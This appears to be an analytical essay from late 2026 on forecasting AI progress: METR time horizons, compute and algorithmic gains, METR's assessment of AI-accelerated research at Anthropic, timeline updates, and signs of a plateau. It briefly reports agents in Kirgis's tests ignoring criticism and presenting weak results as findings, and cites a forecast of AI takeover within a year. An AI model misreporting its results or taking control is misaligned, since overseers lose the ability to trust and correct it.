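Here H is the time horizon today and d is the doubling time in months. METR's November update gives 27 hours for H and about 3.6 months for d. At that rate, the horizon doubles 3.33 times in a year and grows about tenfold, to 272 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. With METR's original doubling time of seven months, the same formula gives only 89 hours, a little over two working weeks.

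To see what a rising growth rate would add, suppose that each doubling takes 10 per cent (an invented figure) less time than the one before it.

| Assumption, starting from 27 hours | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 89 hours | 291 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 272 hours | 2,740 hours |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10 per cent less | 389 hours | 37,000 hours |

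After one year, METR would struggle to tell the last two rows apart, given how wide its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already was. After two years, they differ by a factor of nearly 14. The doubling times in the last row shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months, so anyone who uses such a curve has to decide where it stops applying.

Horizons could grow in this way even if AI research did not speed up. Ajeya Cotra argued on her blog Planned Obsolescence in February that very long software projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks. Several people can divide up a month's work, though they can't usefully share debugging one failing test. If all large projects can be divided like this, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing the others. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing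 a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

These numbers apply to paid work only if the trend carries over. In OpenAI researchers' daily work, the company's agents handle tasks only about a tenth as long as public models handle in METR's tests, at a similar success rate. If real work improves at the same rate as METR's results, starting the formula from 2.7 hours instead of 27 delays every result by only a year with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and by almost two years with a doubling time of seven months.

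OpenAI's figures suggest a slightly slower rate than METR's. Agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent in about eight months. If success falls with task length as steeply as in the earlier invented example, their horizon became 3.4 times as long, doubling every four and a half months. That steepness is a guess, and the researchers were delegating harder work by the end.

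Revenue is a rougher check, because customers pay for work they find useful. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covered. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total was rising. That alone would have sped up the total's growth, even if neither company grew any faster than before.

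### Computing power and better methods

Extending a trend is risky if you don't know what produces it, so forecasters also estimate the inputs. They often combine two of them into "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. An older forecast, *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, estimated that training compute grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together make 15-fold. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) put the efficiency gain at about sixfold a year. Combined with the same fivefold growth in training compute, that would make effective compute grow 30-fold a year.

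A small experiment found much slower gains. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose a published training recipe and a public text dataset. They trained small models on different combinations and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If the two reductions multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year.

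Scale probably explains part of the difference from Ho and colleagues' estimate. Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of the 10^26 commonly used as a yardstick for frontier models. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small runs and a great deal in large ones.

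The experiment also covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared downloadable models that predict text equally well. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models. Roughly half of the open models' progress therefore came from later stages such as reinforcement learning, though Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models may differ.

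Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), whereas outsiders had usually guessed higher.

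Kaplan's charts also include three models that Anthropic has not released, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Progress at Anthropic had evidently not levelled off by November, and it did not depend on ever larger training runs. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because a company that spends less on each final training run still needs chips to test its ideas.

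### What AI adds to researchers' work

Labour is the third input, and it could make growth speed up. If better models help researchers find better methods sooner, those methods produce better models, which help the researchers even more.

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's engineers each added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July METR (2026) calculated how much more a researcher who used to spend half the working day on code could get done. A standard economic formula raises the eightfold gain to the power of one half, which gives 2.8 times as much. If AI mostly speeds up code that matters less, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It falls further if AI writes twice as many lines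 as a person would for the same result.

Surveys give similar or larger numbers but are harder to trust. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Anthropic's staff reported that its Mythos model made them about four times as productive, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged this gain very unlikely to be real. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing, and counting a missing answer as a "no".

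### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

METR then tried to measure the effect on progress itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

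The published case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result varies a good deal with the method. Other analyses of the data gave values from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its newer models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

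METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers told METR of "signs of life". Most of the extra speed must therefore have come from people working with AI.

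Unreleased models affect the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no change in the rate of progress before or after it. The internal models make that interpretation hard to defend, but outsiders can't test those models.

Outsiders also cannot examine most of METR's reasons. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers. Even the people who saw this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. METR disclosed that a member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work.

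The assessment is still better evidence than a staff survey, because METR looked at what the models could do and not only at how productive people felt. It supports a real acceleration on well-specified tasks at one company, but the size of that acceleration, especially the 80 per cent figure, is much less certain. Lorica (2026) warns in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it's unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

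### From faster research to superintelligence

The day after METR published, Cotra argued that the finding was a bigger deal than it sounded. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned from the doubled rate of progress back to the work behind it:

1. Ability grows through more computing power and better methods. Growth in computing power has not sped up, so better methods must account for the whole increase. If they used to supply half of all progress, they must now advance three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for two to three times.
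2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Methods that advance two to three times as fast therefore need four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. The figure today may be about ten.

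A tenfold gain in labour here means researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and talking to each other. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, which Cotra finds surprisingly close.

Her tenfold figure depends heavily on the second step, which gives labour a weight of half. With a weight of 70 per cent, tripling the speed at which methods advance would take only about five times the labour, and with 30 per cent it would take 39 times. METR's calculation in July gave less than threefold. The models have improved since then, but part of the difference probably comes from the assumptions.

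Cotra then considers how the effect could compound. If AI lets researchers do a year's work in a month, the next models should arrive sooner and shorten the work again. She says the "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year. The research group Forethought says that a fixed supply of chips for experiments and training runs that last months would slow such a loop, but it thinks more efficient methods could ease both constraints.

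On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning that an AI company would choose a research staff made up entirely of AI over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

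They use several methods, which give different dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| What they extend | Date | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recent gains in research judgement | July or September 2027 | Leaves out further speed-up from automation |
| AI's share of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 | Leaves out further speed-up from automation |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 | Staff may overestimate; a constant growth rate may be too slow |
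| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's finding | February 2027 | The model had considered METR's finding very unlikely |

Much of the evidence behind the dates comes from a single company, so they do not independently confirm one another. Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment as the biggest influence on their forecasts. They calculate that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this a chance of under 4 per cent for November. They could not firmly establish why the model had been wrong, and they warn that they published in a hurry and may have made errors.

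The group had already moved away from extrapolating time horizons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon, if any, would let a company do without its programmers. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that companies could do without programmers once coding reached 20 times normal speed. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and puts that point in May 2028.

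Changing only the starting figure can move that date by more than a year and a half. An earlier METR study found gains of between 4 and 20 per cent, which METR thought too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 20 per cent gives a date of May 2029, while starting from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported gives September 2027.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

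Some forecasts can now be checked against results. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about five hours. For a year later, the formula gives 16 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months and 50 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. METR's figure of 27 hours corresponds to a doubling every 4.9 months. The true pace was probably faster, because METR used harder tasks in 2026, and Opus 4.5 would presumably have had a shorter horizon on those.

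In January, Cotra guessed 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By February she expected more than 100 hours, which the public models tested in November did not reach. Estimates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. As early as March, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the 50% horizon at between a month and several years for software jobs that are easy to check. It put the horizon much lower if the agent has to be highly reliable.

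*AI 2027* erred in the other direction at first. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that progress on its numerical predictions was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. They raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July, and the August update gave 70 to 90 per cent. In November Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. It would be odd for benchmark progress to stay behind the scenario for long while the speed of research is ahead of it, since faster research should soon raise benchmark scores.

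Their expectations also changed quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Eli Lifland's median in August was January 2030, and he gave a 10 per cent chance that such AI would arrive after October 2070. A forecaster with a range that wide can move the median by years without the earlier forecast having been clearly wrong.

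People outside the companies underestimated the acceleration in 2026. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Mowshowitz argues that this mistake was avoidable, because people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up, and because six weeks before METR's assessment Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5.

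Insiders' forecasts aren't always right either. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* doubted this forecast. AI has reached that level in mathematics, but nobody has shown that it has in most other disciplines, and only a few months of the forecast period remain.

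Other well-known forecasters revised their views in November. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. They were largely reacting to the same METR document, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond it.

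### A passing stage or a lasting pattern

If AI improves at the same rate in every field, the fields where it does badly will later reach the level its best fields have now. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a field where AI's horizon is a tenth as long as in software would be one year behind. The claim that AGI is already here in some fields would then describe a brief stage, and people would have little reason to argue about whether to call that stage AGI.

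The gap grows if other fields improve more slowly. Suppose AI's horizon in software starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, while in another field it starts at 2.7 hours and doubles every seven months. Within a year, the ratio would rise from ten to 31. Even so, the slower field would reach 27 hours in just under two years. "AGI in some fields" would describe a lasting pattern only if progress elsewhere were much slower than this, or if AI could reach a longer horizon and still lack something a job requires, such as the ability to learn from experience.

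Faster AI research could increase the unevenness at first. METR found the acceleration on well-specified tasks, so AI may be helping researchers most with abilities that a computer can score. For the loop to reach every field, AI would have to become good at deciding which research is worth doing. In a typical run of the AI Futures Project's model that matches METR's finding, AI's research judgement already equalled that of a median researcher in September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with tests by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents ignored repeated criticism of their experiments and presented weak results as findings. But those agents ran on public models, and Anthropic's researchers were using stronger ones.

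## What could make progress level off, and how it would show

Extending a trend works until something stops it. Sceptics have proposed several things that might stop this one, from a shortage of text to a shortage of electricity, but they don't all predict the same outcome. People who say that AI will plateau may mean any of these:

- A halt: the best models stop getting better at hard tasks.
- A slowdown: the best models keep getting better, but each step takes much longer.
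- Saturation in one field: models keep improving, but customers there gain little from it because older models were good enough.
- A chosen limit: developers know how to build a more capable model and decide not to.

Even if progress slowed and the doubling time of METR's horizons went back from 3.6 months to seven, horizons would still more than triple every year. Saturation may be what Masad had in mind when he said in April 2026 that coding models were levelling off. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, describes something similar, with the top models now so alike that companies increasingly compete on cost and reliability. Only the leaders' advantage had levelled off, since benchmark scores were still rising quickly.

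### Running out of text

AI companies have increased the amount of text they use for pretraining much faster than people write new text. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* cites projections that developers could run out of high-quality human writing between 2026 and 2032.

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The panel for its third report, published on 10 November 2026, thinks the shortage has begun. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but finds that scaling now lacks enough new, high-quality data and that computing power for frontier models costs too much.

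The panel still expects progress, mainly from better algorithms and from smaller models that reason for longer, which is close to what Kaplan describes at Anthropic. Its claim is about one way of improving AI, and ability could keep rising in other ways. The panel also warns that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it". That caution is reasonable, since people in the field underestimated in 2021 how far scaling would go, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026).

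The AI Index's view of training data is less pessimistic. According to besthub.dev's summary, *2026 AI Index*, no shortage is imminent. AI-written text can't yet replace human text in pretraining, but mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster. Training on AI-written text also works well for narrow tasks such as generating code.

Reinforcement learning also avoids the shortage of text, because the model can learn from its own attempts wherever a computer can score them. The shortage should therefore slow progress least in programming and mathematics, and most in fields where only people can judge the result. It would probably make AI's abilities more uneven before it stopped progress altogether.

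### Falling returns to larger models

Researchers track pretraining with a number called log-perplexity, or loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". Researchers repeat this for every word or word fragment in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 50 per cent would score 0.69, and a better model would score lower.

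Loss falls as training runs grow, roughly according to this rule:

L = E + A / C^a

L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and E is the loss that no model could avoid, because some of the text is unpredictable. Researchers fit the constants A and a to past results. If a is 0.15, which is close to published estimates, a developer needs about 100 times as much computing power to halve the avoidable loss, L − E. Returns to scale have therefore been falling all along, including in the years when AI improved fastest.

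Small gains in accuracy can still make a big difference to long tasks. If an agent fails whenever it gets a step wrong, an error rate of 1 per cent per step gives it an even chance of completing 69 steps. Halving the error rate raises that to 138 steps.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's loss figures for the first time in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The losses were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

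OpenAI's figures include a real plateau. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Only GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but almost all of the improvement came after pretraining.

Then the loss began to fall again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it has dropped by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast as before. Raschka takes the figures as proof that pretraining is not plateauing, though he would like to see them plotted against computing power. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop OpenAI got from better methods and how much from more computing power.

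A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, the steep fall is a catch-up and will end. This explanation fits the timing well, though gw presents it as the default and doesn't claim to have proved it.

The measurement has weaknesses too. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. When Ivanov tested open models, code and ordinary web pages gave similar results, which slightly weakens one version of this worry. Broader measures of ability don't show the same sudden change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation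 that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. Whatever the reason, loss has been a poor guide to the speed of progress. It was nearly flat while ability rose, then fell seven times faster without ability speeding up as much.

### One-off gains from reinforcement learning

Companies could scale up reinforcement learning cheaply because they had spent so little on it. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on pretraining and $1 million on reinforcement learning. Spending ten times as much on reinforcement learning adds only 9 per cent to the bill. The next tenfold increase nearly doubles the bill, and the one after that brings it to $1.1 billion. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

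Reinforcement learning produced large gains while it was still inexpensive. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, from around the time of GPT-5, predicted that if the rapid growth in METR's time horizons came from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining, the catch-up would move the long-term trend forward by less than a year and then stop. The growth lasted longer than that, and METR still measured a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026, more than a year after GPT-5.

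Companies may have caught up at different times. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If both companies took the same step, AI-assisted research isn't needed to explain Anthropic's acceleration, which challenges METR's guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of it. But nostalgebraist describes a lasting increase in speed, which gives no reason to expect a slowdown, whereas the earlier comment predicted a single jump.

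Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found one measure on which progress did not speed up when reasoning models arrived. The measure is based on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. Gains from this training may therefore depend on how closely a task resembles it, and may run out sooner in some fields than others.

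### Electricity, chips and money

Global AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, and almost all of it depends on chips from a single foundry in Taiwan. A war or serious accident there could immediately interrupt that growth.

Electricity is a slower constraint. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The agency attributes this constraint to delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centres than local grids can support, and they won't build all of them.

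These figures are hard to reconcile with computing power continuing to grow at its recent rate. Growing 3.3-fold a year means growing about 390-fold in five years. Even if AI's electricity use grew fivefold in that time, chips would have to do nearly 80 times as much work per unit of energy. The growth of computing power will probably slow well before 2030 unless chips improve extraordinarily fast or governments and companies build power supplies faster than the agency expects.

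Politics and money could tighten the limit further. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. The AI100 panel says that investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms and that "AI is not yet paying its way". The AI Index finds that AI companies' revenue is growing at historically fast rates, but their computing costs are at record levels. Investors can fund such growth for years, but not indefinitely.

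Progress would continue even if training runs stopped growing, because methods would keep improving. If effective compute now grows 30-fold a year, the sixfold gain from better methods would remain, which is about 53 per cent of the former pace on the logarithmic scale that forecasters use. Under Patel and Han's much lower estimate of efficiency gains, about 28 per cent would remain. Both percentages are probably too high, since researchers also need chips to test new methods.

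### Research that gets harder

Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. Ramez Naam, the critic of METR's chart, uses this point in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) to argue against the idea that AI will improve itself explosively. He argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

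A simplified calculation shows what that implies. Let r be the extra improvement that AI's help produces for each unit of improvement. One unit leads to r more, then r² more, and so on, which adds up to:

total = 1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

This holds when r is below 1. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. A loop that must become five to ten times stronger to reach 1 has an r between 0.1 and 0.2. With AI's contribution, a 10 per cent improvement by human researchers would then grow to between 11 and 12.5 per cent, which is useful but not explosive.

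*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, reaches nearly the opposite result. It finds that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which suggests a self-sustaining feedback loop. But researchers also got many more chips over the same years. If the extra chips caused some of the progress, this comparison overstates the loop's strength.

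*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines how long each pass through the loop takes. Ability can grow towards infinity by a fixed date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, which is unlikely in the near future because training runs last months. The paper also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without approaching infinity by a fixed date, so progress could still be fast without an explosion.

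Naam doesn't predict a plateau either. He expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" compared with nearly any other technology, though he says he could be wrong. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published less than six weeks after he wrote, weakens his argument that progress showed no sign of accelerating. His estimate of the loop's strength matters most if money or electricity runs short. Progress would then slow along with the supply of chips and researchers, unless the loop were strong enough for AI to keep progress going by itself.

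Some sceptics think that extra effort on current methods won't be enough because models lack abilities, such as learning on the job, that will take new ideas to develop. If they are right, progress might stop on work that requires months of experience while scores on short tasks keep rising. Recent models that got better at a board game with practice are early evidence against this view.

### Limits that developers choose

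On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, based on safety rather than what is technically possible. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control.

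Pachocki had suggested perplexity as one of the measures eight days earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki named neither a level for the first limit nor a date. Until companies agree on both, this remains a proposal, and it has not slowed any company down.

A limit on perplexity alone would probably slow progress rather than halt it. Ivanov studied 19 open reasoning models and estimated that, at a fixed perplexity, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall. If closed models behave the same way, which he considers far from certain, such a limit could at most halve the rate of progress.

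Developers could also meet the limit without building weaker models. Ivanov's example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, yet it could be as capable as any other model. Kaplan's more practical objection is that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss would then stay flat because of the agreement, while its models kept improving at mathematics and code, much as they did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

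### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Growth that will eventually stop can look exactly like growth that won't. Suppose two abilities both start at 1 and grow at the same rate at first. One keeps doubling, while the other has a ceiling of 1,000 and follows the standard curve for limited growth, where n is the number of doublings the unlimited ability has made:

y = 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−n))

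| Doublings | Without a ceiling | With a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |

After five doublings the curves differ by 3 per cent. METR's margin of error for a single model can be many times wider, so the difference would be too small to detect.

Signs of a slowdown would also appear late. On the limited curve, when ability reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have lengthened to four months, a change METR could easily mistake for noise. Less than a year later, ability would be at half its ceiling and growing at half its original rate. A steady trend up to November 2026 is therefore good evidence that AI was not yet close to a ceiling, but poor evidence about what will happen by 2028.

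This is a problem for sceptics too. Nobody can tell from the early part of the curve where progress will level off, so even someone who is sure that it will can't know whether the limit is just above today's models or far beyond human ability.

### When a test runs out of room

Benchmark scores can level off while models keep improving, because they can't exceed 100 per cent. Suppose each new model makes half as many mistakes as the last, so that scores go from 60 to 80, 90, 95 and 97.5 per cent. The gains shrink from 20 points to 2.5 and the chart flattens, even though each model cuts mistakes by the same factor. If the marking scheme has wrong answers for 2 per cent of the questions, even a perfect model will score only about 98 per cent.

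The AI Index warns that AI is progressing faster than the evaluations meant to measure it. METR had the same problem when its longest tasks became too short to measure the best models. A researcher who suspects a plateau can plot the error rate instead of the score, or give the same models a harder test. If the newer model is clearly better on the harder test, the old one was too easy to show the improvement.

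### How earlier calls turned out

In November 2024, news organisations reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved less than the company had hoped. A month later Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on. OpenAI's loss figures suggest that these warnings were largely right about the company's pretraining over the next year. But they were misleading about what AI would be able to do, because OpenAI had already shown its first reasoning model in September 2024, and reinforcement learning became the main source of progress.

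GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, and many people again took this as a sign of a plateau, although critics such as Gary Marcus were attacking only "pure scaling". Three months later, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon than GPT-5. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR revised its estimates in early 2026 and found that horizons had grown about tenfold a year among models released in 2025, compared with 3.3-fold in its original trend. This made 2025 one of the fastest periods METR had measured.

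Masad's remark about coding models in April 2026 is harder to judge, because he may have meant that the leading models had become interchangeable. It was a poor forecast of ability, because the public models that METR tested in November could complete much longer programming tasks than those available in the spring.

In each case people took a true observation about one method or product and applied it to AI in general. Each time, companies found another source of gains: reasoning models in 2024, then larger reinforcement learning runs, then pretraining again in 2026. They may not have another ready when this one runs out. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, but he works for a company trying to produce those advances.

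### What would count as a plateau now

METR's time horizons are the simplest test, provided that METR keeps adding longer tasks. The best horizon was 27 hours in November 2026. If it were still below 60 hours a year later, progress would clearly have slowed, because the doubling time would have lengthened to more than ten months, slower than METR's average for 2019 to 2025. If it were still near 27 hours, progress would appear to have stopped.

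Evidence of a plateau would be stronger if several developers stalled at the same time, because one company can have problems of its own, as OpenAI's long trouble with pretraining shows. Researchers would also need to know about unreleased models. A company may hold back its best system for safety reasons or because it is too expensive to run, and the public would see a plateau that doesn't exist inside the company.

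Trends in computing power would also help explain a stall. If AI ability stalls because power stations and chip factories are late, progress should resume once they open. If it stalls while training runs keep growing and researchers keep finding more efficient methods, the current approach is probably close to its limit.

Progress can also be checked on real work, without relying on benchmarks. In November, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks. If that figure stayed below 50 per cent for another year on tasks of similar difficulty, the practical value of agents would have levelled off in at least one demanding workplace, whatever METR's chart showed.

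Pachocki expects more transformative abilities once log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. At the rate of decline since February 2026, a developer would need about five months to get from 0.76 to 0.70. If models reach that range but can do little that their predecessors couldn't, better text prediction will have stopped making models much more capable.

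## How widely and deeply AI is used at work

Whether existing models could still yield large returns depends partly on how much people already use them. Chris Pedregal said we are 5 percent of the way through the AI transformation of work, but the figure depends heavily on what one measures. Most working-age Americans now use generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images), but it assists with only about 6 percent of their working hours. Its effect on national productivity is still too small to detect.

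### People who use AI

In January 2026, more than 800 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's population, used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026). This figure doesn't distinguish occasional personal use, such as asking for a recipe, from heavy use at work, such as an engineer running agents all day.

The Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of American adults aged 18 to 64, measures AI use at work separately from other uses. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that 62 per cent of these adults used generative AI in May 2026, up from 45 per cent in August 2024. The share of workers using it for their jobs rose from 33 to 45 per cent.

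Fewer workers use AI regularly than have tried it. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports on a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees, in which half had used AI in their jobs at some point in the year but only 28 per cent used it daily or weekly. In March, 55 per cent of workers told the Census Bureau that they had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks, such as writing or searching for information. Of those users, 30 per cent hadn't used it in the past week and 24 per cent had used it every day, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026).

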